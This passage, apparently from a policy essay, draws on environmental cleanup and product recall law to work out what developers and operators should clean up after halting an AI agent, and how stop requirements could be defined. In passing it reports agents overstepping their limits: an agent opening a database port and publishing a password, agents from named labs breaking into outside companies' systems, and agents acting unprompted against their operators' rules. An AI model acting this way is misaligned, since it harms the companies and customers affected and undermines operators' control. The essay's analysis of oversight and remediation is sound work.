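Suppose the shop's employee finds 20 leftover effects by reading the action log. A colleague who hasn't seen that list scans the live systems and finds 18, of which 15 are also on the employee's list. The colleague found 15 of the employee's 20, or 75%. If the colleague also found 75% of all the leftover effects, the total is 18 / 0.75 = 24. Together the two found 20 + 18 − 15 = 23, so one is probably still missing, though with numbers this small it could easily be none or three.

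The estimate is reliable only if an item found in one search is no more likely to be found in the other. In practice, both searches tend to find the obvious items and miss the obscure ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

The encoded secrets at Hugging Face show how badly this can go wrong. Suppose there are 100 secrets, and two people run the same simple search and find the same 25. The formula gives 25 × 25 / 25 = 25, which suggests that they have found everything, even though they missed 75.

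A partly shared blind spot is harder to notice. Suppose an agent leaves 40 items, 20 easy to find and 20 hard, and two searches each find 18 of the easy ones and 2 of the hard ones. Each list has 20 items, and about 16 items appear on both, so the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 16 = 25. The searchers have found 24 items between them, so they think only one is missing when 16 are.

The estimate can also be too high. If one list has a server's name and the other has its network address, the same server looks like two items and the overlap shrinks. The overlap also shrinks if the searchers deliberately look in different places. Sharing notes too early increases the overlap and so lowers the estimate. The searchers should therefore search the same systems using different sources, and compare results only when both have finished.

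An operator should treat the estimated number of items as a minimum. An estimate well above the number already found is a good reason to keep searching, but a match doesn't show that the search is complete.

The items that only one person found are often more useful than the estimate. If the five that the colleague missed are all settings inside servers, the scan probably doesn't cover them. Any such setting that is also missing from the action log would be on neither list, so the employee should log in to each server and check.

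## Cleanup duties in environmental and product recall law

Lawmakers have long had to deal with harm that continues after its source has stopped. Chemicals stay in the ground after a factory stops dumping them, and thousands of dangerous heaters stay in people's homes after a company stops selling them. Environmental law and product recall law set out who has to clean up, how thoroughly, and who pays. Only some of these rules would work well for the effects an agent leaves behind.

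### Love Canal and Superfund

Between 1942 and 1953, Hooker Chemical buried about 21,000 tons of chemical waste in Love Canal, an unfinished canal in Niagara Falls, New York. It then covered the waste and sold the land to the local school board for $1. By 1978, chemicals were seeping into basements and the state was moving families out. The federal government put the site on its list of the most contaminated places in 1983 and took it off in 2004. The cleanup cost nearly $400 million. Most of the waste is still there, under a cap and surrounded by drains that need ongoing maintenance.

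Partly because of Love Canal, Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980, usually called Superfund after the fund it created. The act allows two kinds of response. A *removal* deals with an urgent danger, for example by taking away leaking drums. A removal paid for by the fund generally has to end within 12 months and cost no more than $2 million. A *remedial action* is a lasting repair, such as treating polluted groundwater for decades.

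The same split makes sense after an agent is halted. An employee should pause the shop's email queue and close its database port within minutes, before anyone knows who was at fault, so these steps are like removals. Repairing 12,000 order records takes longer and needs more care.

According to the text of the act on govinfo, the US government's online document service, four groups can be liable for a contaminated site:

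- its current owner and operator
- whoever owned or operated it when the dumping took place
- anyone who arranged for the disposal of waste there
- transporters who took waste there and chose the site

Responsible parties may have to pay for the government's cleanup, other people's necessary cleanup costs, damage to natural resources, and studies of health effects. The government doesn't need to prove that they were careless. They escape liability only by showing that the sole cause was a natural disaster, a war, or an unconnected third party whose foreseeable acts they had taken precautions against. A company that ignores a cleanup order without good reason may also owe punitive damages of one to three times what its refusal cost the government's cleanup fund.

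Companies can insure against this liability or get a business partner to agree to reimburse them, but the government can still pursue them. Under a similar rule for agents, a developer's terms of service could settle whether the developer or the operator finally bears the cost, but they wouldn't stop a third company whose server the agent had damaged from claiming against either.

### Dividing the cost

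Often several companies contributed to the contamination at a site, and some of them no longer exist. Courts can make any remaining company pay for the whole cleanup unless it shows a reasonable way to divide the harm. A company that has paid more than its share can then sue the others.

*Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), a Supreme Court case, shows how such a division can work. A chemical distributor in California had gone out of business and left a polluted site, on which governments had spent more than $8 million by 1998. Two railway companies owned part of the land. The trial judge calculated their share from three figures:

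- Their land was 19% of the site.
- The distributor had leased it for 45% of the time it was in business.
- The chemicals that had caused the pollution there accounted for about 66% of the contamination.

Multiplying these gives 0.19 × 0.45 × 0.66, or about 6%. The judge increased this by half to allow for errors, and the Supreme Court accepted the resulting 9%.

The Court also ruled that Shell, which supplied one of the chemicals, owed nothing, although Shell knew that some of it spilled during deliveries. A company arranges for disposal only if it intends to dispose of something, and Shell intended to sell a useful product. The developer of an AI model could make the same argument, so Superfund's four groups would be a poor template for any law meant to make developers share the cost.

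Dividing the cost may also be harder with agents. Suppose the shop's own agent opened the database port, a contractor's agent published the database password, and an intruder used both. Neither mistake alone would have caused the loss, so the shop and the contractor can't work out how to split it just from an action log of what each agent did.

Superfund also protects people who help with an official cleanup from liability, unless they are negligent. Similar protection would be useful when cleaning up after an agent, because much of that work depends on outsiders, such as registry staff who delete a package or a hosting company that closes an account. They may hesitate to help if a mistake could make them liable for the whole incident.

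### Planning and paying in advance

Superfund deals largely with past contamination. The US rules for facilities that handle hazardous waste today are meant to prevent more of it by making companies plan the cleanup in advance. Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, a facility must close in a way that minimises later maintenance and controls the escape of waste after closure as far as necessary to protect people and the environment.

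Each facility needs a written closure plan. Once the regulator approves it, the plan becomes a condition of the facility's permit, according to J. J. Keller's *Closure plan; amendment of plan*, a reprint of the rule. The plan has to cover the most waste the facility will ever hold. A qualified engineer must certify the finished closure. If waste stays in the ground, the company normally has to look after the site for another 30 years, and a named person or office keeps the plan for that care.

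The company also has to show that it can pay for closure. It estimates what closure would cost if an outside contractor did the work at the most expensive point in the facility's life. It then guarantees that amount with a trust fund, a bond, a bank's letter of credit or insurance, or with its own assets if its finances are strong enough. Unless the company relies on its own assets, the money should still be available if it goes bankrupt.

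The closure plan probably carries over to agents better than the other rules do. An operator can't predict everything an agent will do, but it knows what the agent's permissions allow, much as a waste company knows the size of its tanks. A closure plan for the shop's agent would list every scheduler, queue, cloud account and package registry the agent can use. It would also give the locations of the action log and backups, and name whoever holds the separate credential for cleanup.

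The guarantee is harder to apply to an agent. Suppose cleaning up after an ordinary hour of the agent's work would take a contractor 20 hours at $100 an hour, or $2,000. During the shop's annual sale, when the agent can email 50,000 customers and change every open order, the worst case might take 300 hours to clean up and leave the shop owing its customers $30,000, for a total of $60,000. Under the hazardous-waste rule, the shop would have to guarantee $60,000 all year, even outside the sale.

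For a small shop, that might cost more than the agent saves. But the shop could lower the estimate by giving the agent less power, for example by limiting it to 500 emails a day without a person's approval. A guarantee would therefore give operators a financial reason to narrow an agent's permissions. Setting the amount would be difficult, because nobody has records of agent cleanup costs comparable to the decades of closure experience that waste companies can draw on.

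### Restoring what would have been there

The EU's Environmental Liability Directive of 2004 covers damage to water, land, and protected species and habitats. The EEB (2025), a network of European environmental groups, explains that the directive works through public authorities rather than private lawsuits. The authorities assess the damage and agree on repairs with whoever is responsible. The aim is to restore nature rather than pay for its loss.

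For damage to water, species and habitats, the directive sets out three kinds of repair, which ERA, Malta's environmental regulator, reproduces in its guidance:

- *Primary remediation* returns the damaged resource to its baseline condition, or towards it.
- *Complementary remediation* makes up for whatever primary remediation can't restore, often at another site.
- *Compensatory remediation* makes up for what is lost while the repair is under way. It consists of further environmental improvements, not payments to the public.

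Suppose a spill kills all 1,000 fish in a river. The company cleans the river, and the population rises steadily over four years but stops at 800. Improving another river so that it supports 200 more fish is complementary remediation. During the four years, the first river was on average 400 fish below the 800 it eventually reached, a loss of 400 × 4 = 1,600 fish-years. A new pond that supports 100 fish for 16 years would compensate for that. (Real calculations usually also give less weight to benefits that arrive later.)

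The directive defines the baseline as the condition that would have existed if the damage had never happened. This is a better target for cleanup after an agent than the last backup, because it allows for later changes. If a customer buys five kettles after an agent corrupts the stock record, restoring the backup would lose the sale.

The three kinds of repair also apply to the shop's damaged orders. Restoring the missing flat numbers from a copy is primary remediation. If no copy existed, the shop could ask customers to confirm their addresses, which would be complementary remediation. The shop should also compensate customers whose parcels went astray in the meantime, for example with free express delivery.

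Substitutes work less well when the loss falls on a particular person. A second river can partly make up for the first because the public benefits from both. If an agent reveals one customer's medical history, protecting other customers' records better does nothing for that customer. The shop can pay them, but it can't give them anything equivalent to the privacy they lost.

The directive also lets authorities end a cleanup short of the baseline if no significant risk remains and further work would cost far more than the environmental benefit justifies. An operator could reasonably use the same standard to justify leaving old log files on an unused test server, but not a password that still works.

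### Recall duties

Recall law covers dangerous products that are already in people's hands. Under the US Consumer Product Safety Act, as published on govinfo, a manufacturer, distributor or retailer must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission immediately if it has information that reasonably suggests a product has a dangerous defect. If the Commission finds a substantial hazard, it can order the company to:

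1. Stop distributing the product, and tell everyone who handles it to stop too.
2. Warn the public, and write to every buyer it knows of.
3. Repair the product, replace it or refund the price, with a deduction for use if the buyer has had it for a year or more.

The company has to submit a plan for the third step. If the plan isn't working, the Commission can change it. If the company largely fails to carry it out, the Commission can withdraw its approval, and the company must then stop distributing the product. In practice, most recalls are voluntary, and the Commission negotiates the terms.

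The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, gives consumers more choice. According to EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's online law library, a company recalling a product must normally offer at least two of three remedies: repair, replacement and refund. Any refund must be at least the price paid. Companies must notify every affected customer they can identify, using any contact details they hold.

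The regulation also requires a recall notice to tell people to stop using the product immediately. The notice may not use words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary", or mention that nobody has reported an accident, because these make people take the danger less seriously. A company whose agent has entered a stranger's system will be tempted to write that it has found no evidence of misuse, but even if true, this could make the recipient less likely to change their passwords.

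If operators also had the duty to report a problem when they reasonably suspect it, rather than after they finish investigating, the organisations an agent harms could start their own cleanup much sooner. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic showed that these organisations may not notice the harm, or may not know whose agent caused it.

Recall law removes the source of a danger but does little about harm already done. A recall of faulty heaters gets them out of people's homes but doesn't rebuild a house that has burned down. Recall is a reasonable model for a faulty package or a faulty version of the agent itself, where the aim is to stop people from using it. Records the agent has deleted and messages people have already read are more like the burned house, whose owner usually has to seek compensation under other laws.

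### How many recalled products get fixed

A recall works only if people respond. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) gives the Commission's figures for 865 cases. In *Recall Reality* (2024), the US campaign group Kids In Danger separately examines the products that consumers already had. For cars, the main sources are *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, and *Opportunities to Improve Repair Rates for Recalled Vehicles* (2024), by GAO, Congress's auditors.

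| Recall | Share corrected | What the owner has to do |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer products, 2014–2016, including unsold stock | 65% | Respond to the notice, if the product has been sold |
| US children's products recalled in 2022, in consumers' hands only | 22% | Respond to the notice |
| US vehicles, recalls begun 2012–2022 | 65.8% | Usually take the vehicle to a dealer |
| US vehicles up to three years old | About 87% | The same, often during a routine service |
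| Takata air bags, United States | Almost 80% | The same, after years of reminders |
| Takata air bags, Australia | 99.9% | The same, or lose the vehicle's registration |
| Vehicles fixed by a software update over the air | "Very high" (no figure) | Almost nothing |

The 65% for consumer products overstates how well recalls reach people who have already bought the product, because it includes unsold stock in warehouses and shops, which is easy to collect. Suppose a company recalls 1,000 toys, of which 600 are unsold and 400 are in people's homes. If it recovers 95% of the first group and 22% of the second, it has corrected 570 + 88 = 658 toys, or 66%, but 312 are still in homes, where children may be playing with them.

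The 22% is uncertain. Kids In Danger requested data on 96 recalls but could use only 34 of the responses, and data on the largest recalls was withheld. The share of dangerous products taken out of use may be higher, because people often throw a cheap toy away without asking for a refund. GAO's *Actions Needed to Improve Processes for Addressing Product Defect Cases* (2020) criticises the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) for relying on a measure that does not count these discarded products. But CPSC studied 32 recalls and found that only about a quarter of the consumers thought to be using the products had contacted the company.

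According to NHTSA, one carmaker found that about 45% of owners with unrepaired vehicles might not be receiving its recall notices. In two surveys, about 40% of owners gave inconvenience as their main reason for not acting on a recall. Owners don't always respond even to a potentially fatal fault, such as the one in Takata's air bags, which could explode and throw metal at the driver and had killed 27 people in the United States by the time of GAO's 2024 report.

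People respond better to a sender they trust. Letters from state vehicle departments led to two to three times as many recall repairs as manufacturers' letters alone. When a Virginia toll road operator emailed about 37,000 of its customers, their repair completion rates were eight to ten times higher than with other methods. These were particular campaigns, and some owners may have been easier to persuade than average. Still, an unknown company whose agent has broken something should probably ask a registry, cloud provider or bank that the recipient already uses to pass on the warning.

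Judging by these figures, a cleanup should leave users as little as possible to do. When a developer hosts an agent's scheduled tasks, it can switch them off for every customer at once, as a carmaker does with a software update. If it instead emails 10,000 customers asking them to do it, and they respond at the same rate as the owners of recalled children's products, about 7,800 will leave the tasks running.

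Automatic repair also has limits. Unlike a carmaker updating its own brake software, a developer that removes servers from its customers' cloud accounts is changing systems it doesn't control, and it can't tell which servers the customers now depend on.

### Where the comparisons break down

Pollution can spread, but inspectors can sample the places it reaches, and removing some of it leaves less. Products can be counted, and many have serial numbers. Information lacks these advantages. If 90 computers have a copy of a customer list and their owners delete 89 of the copies, anyone with the last one can make another 90. The operator also may not know how many copies existed, as with the downloads of the shop's package.

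The waste at Love Canal was contained, and an operator can sometimes do the same with what an agent leaves behind. The operator can contain a leaked password, key or token by replacing it, but can't do this for addresses, private messages or medical records. Withdrawing a software package contains it only partly.

The time scales also differ. Regulators can take months to choose a remedy for polluted groundwater, which may move only a few metres in that time, whereas the shop's queue sent 10 emails a minute. An official could review a closure plan before an agent starts work, but waiting for official approval of each step after a halt would often do more harm than the occasional mistake.

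Strict liability also creates legal costs. *Superfund and Transaction Costs* (Acton and Dixon, 1992), a RAND study, found that 88% of what the insurers it examined had spent on Superfund claims went on legal and similar costs. For a group of very large industrial companies, the share was about 21%. Much of the insurers' money went on disputes over whether their policies covered pollution. An agent incident involving a developer, an operator, a cloud provider and several insurers could easily lead to similar disputes.

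Liability can also discourage useful work. Because Superfund can make a site's new owner pay for old pollution, developers often preferred clean farmland to abandoned factories, which left the factories polluted for longer. Congress has since changed the law several times, partly to relieve some groups of liability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act*. Similarly, a company that takes over a failed competitor's systems might prefer to let them run unattended if it became liable for everything the competitor's agents had left there.

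Legal scholars have used environmental law and the law of dangerous activities as models for dealing with digital harm. In *Data Pollution*, Ben-Shahar (2019) argues that the misuse of personal data harms society as well as the people it describes, just as factory smoke harms people besides the factory's customers. He considers taxes, limits on data collection, and liability for leaks. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes treating some AI development like blasting with explosives, so that whoever causes damage pays for it even if they were careful. He also proposes compulsory insurance, which resembles the financial guarantees required of waste facilities.

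Both mainly address how to make companies take account of the harm they might cause, rather than how to repair it afterwards. Maas (2023), in *AI is Like…*, is more wary of such comparisons. He reviews dozens of analogies for AI and warns that adopting one without much thought can lead policymakers to the wrong rules. For example, calling leaked data "pollution" could encourage a law that pays for years of searching for copies, when the people in the data would benefit more from an immediate warning.

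## What a stop requirement should make developers clean up

Lawmakers wrote the rules on pollution and recalls for other kinds of harm. They have also begun to write rules for stopping AI systems, but these mostly cover the system itself and hardly cover the effects it leaves behind.

### Stop rules in the EU and the United States

The EU's AI Act requires a way to stop high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who gets a loan. According to the European Commission's copy of *Article 14*, the person overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a "halt in a safe state".

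The Act doesn't define a safe state, and other parts of the article support different readings of the term. The overseer must also be able to "override or reverse the output". If an agent's output includes every change it makes through its tools, this requirement comes close to a duty to make those changes reversible. But the Act's examples of outputs are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, so lawmakers more likely had in mind something like a person overturning a refused loan. *Article 14* also requires human oversight of these systems "during the period in which they are in use". A developer could argue that this period, and therefore the duty, ends when the system is halted. A regulator could reply that a job the system scheduled is still part of its use.

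Under the Act's duty to take corrective action, a developer with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall it. The Act defines a recall as a measure that aims to return the system to its developer, take it out of service or disable it. A developer could therefore complete a recall by disabling an agent for every customer, even if the agent's scheduled jobs kept running.

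None of these duties apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Even then, they probably won't cover the online shop's agent, because looking after a shop's computers is not on the list.

California came close to adopting a more explicit rule in 2024. A bill called SB 1047 would have required companies that spent more than $100 million on training a very large model to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the model's training and every copy and modified version under the developer's control. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. A full shutdown would have done far more than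 a stop button, but it would not have covered emails an agent had already queued, which would still have been sent.

The California law that followed, SB 53, has no shutdown requirement. Since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and to report those incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports. A developer could promise a thorough cleanup in its plan, but neither law requires it to. Congress is still debating how to regulate the most capable models, and the most relevant federal document is voluntary guidance.

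### What official guidance adds

That document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, the US agencies for technical standards, signals intelligence and cyber security. It sets out ten practices for companies that train and test highly capable agents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments where companies test AI models.

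The practices come closer to addressing leftover effects than the laws do. Companies should identify the ways an agent could persist in their systems, keep clean versions to recover from, and build ways to block, contain or end an agent's activity quickly. After an incident, they should verify that the agents are contained before letting them resume, and coordinate with anyone affected.

The guidance covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules. Actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions count as instructed, so they don't meet the definition. This definition helps investigators separate an agent's own misbehaviour from an ordinary attack, but it would be too narrow for a cleanup duty. An open database port is equally dangerous whether the agent opened it unprompted, because an attacker tricked it,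 or because an employee asked for it and then forgot.

*Securing AI testing environments*, published by Australia's cyber security agency (ASD's ACSC) on November 12, 2026, advises testers to use short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly, and to test their emergency shutdown procedures. It does not cover agents in production, but the advice would help there too. The session token that the shop's agent issued at 13:30 was valid for 12 hours. If it had been valid for 15 minutes, it would have expired before anyone stopped the agent.

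In May 2026, security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published a joint guide on agents in ordinary use. It is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). Secondary tasks, agents that start other agents, and unclear chains of delegation can all remain after an agent is stopped. Strategic Partnerships' summary of the guide, *Federal cybersecurity officials urge safeguards for agentic AI deployment*, mentions all three as risks to a company's operations.

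### What a safe state could mean

A machine's safe state is often different from being switched off. A crane that lifts scrap metal with an electromagnet drops its load if someone cuts the power, so its safe state is with the load on the ground. For a software agent, "safe state" could mean at least four things.

| Possible meaning | When the shop would reach it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
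| The agent takes no further actions | At 14:00, when the employee stops it | The queue sends ten more emails a minute, and the price job runs within the hour |
| Nothing the agent started is still working | Once the employee has also dealt with the queue, the price job and the servers | Someone could use the API key or the session token |
| The agent has no remaining access | Once both credentials have stopped working | Strangers can reach the database through the open port, and the faulty code is still handling orders |
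| Everything is as it would have been without the agent | Never completely | Customers have read the 40 emails, and other companies have downloaded the package |

"In a safe state" has to mean more than taking no further actions, because otherwise every halt would be safe and the phrase would add nothing. Requiring full restoration would be too strong, because it takes hours at best and some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email that 40 people have already read.

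The two meanings in between are more useful, but they don't cover the open database port, because it isn't work in progress and it gives access to strangers rather than to the agent. Notes the agent saved for later are also easy to miss. Lu points out that saved instructions, shared memory and changed configurations can affect other agents and programs after a run has ended.

A better definition would be that nothing under the operator's control is still making matters worse. The employee then has to close the port, because an intruder has more chances the longer it stays open. They also have to replace the faulty code or take that part of the website offline. They can repair the 12,000 order records later, as long as nobody uses them to ship parcels before then. The server that supplies the product photos can stay on.

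The requirement must be limited to what the operator controls, because a stop can't affect anything else. Lu makes the same point about testing, where a shutdown can end only activity that the evaluator still controls. Restoration is then a separate duty with a longer deadline. *The first five minutes of incident response* (Heaton, 2026) quotes a similar principle for incidents in general, that the first minutes are about "ensuring the system can still be fixed later".

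The definition also needs a time limit. If a developer's stop function takes an hour to reach a safe state, all 260 of the shop's waiting emails will have gone out by then. Fifteen minutes would be a reasonable general limit, with a much shorter one for anything that sends messages or money.

### Five possible duties

A law could require anything from just halting the agent to fully protecting against irreversible harm. Each duty in this table includes the ones above it.

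| Duty | Test of compliance | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Halt only | Press stop during a long task and check that the agent chooses no further actions | Small, since most products already have some kind of stop |
| End delegated work and access | Have an agent schedule a job, queue messages, start another agent and issue a key; press stop, wait 15 minutes and check that none of them still works | Connecting the stop to every scheduler, queue and login system, plus occasional outages |
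| Keep an inventory | Have an agent make 50 known changes by different routes and count how many the inventory lists | Storage, and protecting a log that may contain customer data |
| Restore and offset | Let other people make changes after the agent's, run the cleanup, and compare the result with what the system would contain if the agent had never acted | Backups, refunds and many hours of skilled work |
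| Prevent or insure irreversible actions | Attempt every irreversible action that the agent's tools allow, and check that the system blocks it, waits for approval or has insurance for it | Delays, approvals and premiums |

A **halt-only** requirement would have changed nothing at the shop, where the employee already had a working stop button. Some products would still have to change to meet it, since a tool can act after its framework has reported a cancelled run, as Khan found.

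If the stop requirement had covered delegated work and access, pressing stop at 14:00 would also have paused the email queue, disabled the price job and blocked both credentials. Otherwise, if an employee had needed ten minutes to find the queue, another 100 emails would have gone out.

But a stop that ended everything would also disable the API key that the new code may need to take orders, and take the product photos offline. The law should let a named person decide to keep something running. That decision is hard to make well in a hurry. Saul (2026), who manages the AWS team that helps customers respond to incidents, advises companies to list every account, key and delegation token in advance. They should also draw up a decision tree that shows what they can isolate without breaking production, and the consequences of doing nothing.

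**Keeping an inventory.** If an inventory had shown the open database port when the agent was halted, the shop's employee could have closed it by 14:05, after 45 minutes instead of 100. A stranger would have had 20 minutes instead of 75 to use the published database password from outside.

An inventory should also record what depends on each item, because people hesitate to remove things when they don't know what will break. *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that 64% of the working credentials found in 2022 by GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked credentials, still worked in January 2026. Those credentials came from many sources, not just agents, but a forgotten agent's key could easily keep working for as long.

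A conscientious operator already does most of the restoring and offsetting. The shop's employee worked for at least two and a half hours, and the shop paid $180 in extra refunds, though no law required it. A legal duty would matter at a company that restored its own website but ignored the customers.

It would also be the hardest of the five to enforce, because it depends on what counts as an acceptable result. An operator and a regulator could easily disagree about that, just as Sufi's ratings of agents' tools often differed from the draft ratings. Requiring a written decision for each item in the inventory, with a reason for anything the operator leaves unrepaired, would be more practical than assigning each kind of action to a fixed class by law.

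**Preventing or insuring irreversible actions.** Of the five duties, only prevention could have kept the wrong emails from reaching the 40 customers and the database password from reaching PyPI. Holding the emails for ten minutes before sending would have stopped all of them, and a person reviewing the package before release might have noticed the password.

Requiring approvals causes many interruptions. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay of recorded runs, their classes would have required about 1.6 approvals per run, and people asked that often may stop reading the requests. Choosing what the agent works on causes fewer interruptions. TechInformed reports that the five countries' guide advises organisations to start with low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Insurance also avoids the interruptions, but it does not remove the harm.

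A law on stopping agents should probably require developers to build products that keep an inventory and that end delegated work and access when stopped. A tester can check both before a product goes on sale, without deciding what a customer should accept as compensation. Prevention makes most sense for actions that could do serious harm, such as making large payments or publishing code that other companies install automatically.

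### Dividing the work

Each cleanup duty should fall on a company that has the logs to see what the agent left behind and the access to clean it up, because the duty achieves little if the company lacks either.

| Party | What it usually holds | Suitable duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The design of the stop function, and the logs and schedules of any agents it hosts | Build and test the stop and the inventory; end the work it hosts; tell operators about faults |
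| Operator | Its own systems and credentials, and knowledge of what the business depends on | Decide what to keep; withdraw access; repair data; contact the people affected |
| Cloud provider | The account's audit log, and control over its servers and keys | List everything that one identity created; revoke keys quickly; delay permanent deletion |
| Package registry | Published files and the accounts that published them | Block further releases; withdraw bad versions; pass on warnings |

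Lawmakers have already divided some responsibilities this way. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer and the operator of a high-risk system must each keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. SB 1047 limited a developer's shutdown duty to the copies it controlled, and separately required companies that run large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's models.

An operator may also be one person with a coding agent on a laptop. That person can't be expected to maintain a tamper-proof log or a list of every scheduler, so the developer's default settings matter more than any duty on the user. The agent could list what is still running whenever the user closes it.

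Companies have started to divide the work. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells customers' security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds. That is reasonable because only the customer knows those bounds, but the customer still needs the developer's product to show what the agent did. The US government regards the division of responsibility as an open question. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which followed a workshop with more than 400 participants, listed clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work.

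Whoever holds an agent's logs should be required to review them. Lowenstein Sandler observes that in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents, the party that caused the harm held the main evidence and reviewed it only after an unrelated prompt. Anthropic had to search 141,006 test runs to find the six relevant ones. All six took place in an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company, so one company was responsible for the setup and another for the model.

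The law firm recommends checking whether contracts with AI companies and their testing partners require notice of incidents that start on their side. Such a requirement protects customers and business partners, but not a company that an agent attacks because its name happens to match a fictional target's, since that company has no contract to rely on. A duty to notify companies without a contract therefore has to come from law.

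### Objections to a cleanup duty

Cleanup can cause new harm, especially if a law pushes companies to automate it. Heaton warns that a hasty rollback can make things worse. ASD's ACSC (2026) lists automated actions without adequate safeguards among the ways badly designed AI systems can give attackers new routes in. If stopping an agent automatically deletes its servers and refunds its sales, anyone who can trigger the stop can do serious damage.

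A law can avoid most of this by requiring automation only for steps that are easy to undo. An employee can resume a paused queue or re-enable a key in a minute. Deleting servers, restoring databases and refunding customers should wait for a person or for code tested for that task. Disabling a key can still interrupt a shop's orders, but that risk is usually smaller than the risk of leaving an unwanted agent's access in place.

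Investigators, however, worry that cleaning up destroys evidence. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) summarises a list of US practices that puts collecting and analysing evidence before shutting down the unwanted activity. Following that order strictly would be a mistake at the shop, because ten more customers would get a wrong email for every minute the employee spent copying logs.

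Pausing usually resolves the conflict, because a paused queue sends nothing and still contains every message. The law should require a copy before anything is deleted or overwritten, but not before the halt. It should also set a minimum period for keeping those copies. Otherwise a company that fears a lawsuit could delete the records of what its agent did and call it cleanup.

The cost of testing is the main difficulty for small developers. A two-person company can't easily build test versions of every cloud service its customers use. A stop requirement could exempt small companies, much as SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but a developer's size is a poor guide to the damage its agent can do. A two-person company can sell an agent with full access to its customers' cloud accounts, and a huge company's agent may only sort photos.

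The duty should therefore grow with the agent's permissions. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* similarly offers criteria for adjusting the Act's existing controls, including human oversight, to the risk. If an agent can only edit files in one folder, its inventory is a list of files and there is little to shut down when it is stopped. Lu also suggests that organisations with few resources could share testing infrastructure and reuse evidence about how well controls worked. A shared set of tests for stop functions would spread the cost, but each developer would still have to test what is different about its own product.

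Developers can fairly object that they have no access to their customers' systems. Giving them that access just for cleanup would be dangerous. A developer that could delete servers in 10,000 companies' accounts would be a very attractive target for thieves, and a mistake in its cleanup program could damage all 10,000 at once.

This is a good argument against making developers restore their customers' data, but a weak one against requiring the stop and the inventory. The developer can build both into the product and test them on its own systems, and they then run with the operator's permissions. The objection doesn't apply to work on the developer's own servers, such as a scheduled task in its cloud.

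A last objection is that ordinary liability already gives companies a reason to clean up, because they may have to pay for the damage if they don't. Liability also lets them choose the best method, while a detailed law could be out of date within a year.

Liability works less well when victims don't know they have a claim, as happened with companies that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into. It also works less well when each loss is small. Few customers would sue over a refund notice that was wrong by $15, even if an agent sent thousands of such notices.

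Some losses also fall outside the rules. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and covers destroyed or corrupted data. But it excludes data used for professional purposes, so it would not cover the shop's 12,000 order records. The shop would have to rely on its contract with the developer, which may limit how much the developer has to pay.

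Liability is better suited to deciding who pays for the remaining harm than to getting an email queue paused within minutes. It would also work better with a cleanup duty, because the inventory would help an injured company show which agent did the damage and who was running it.
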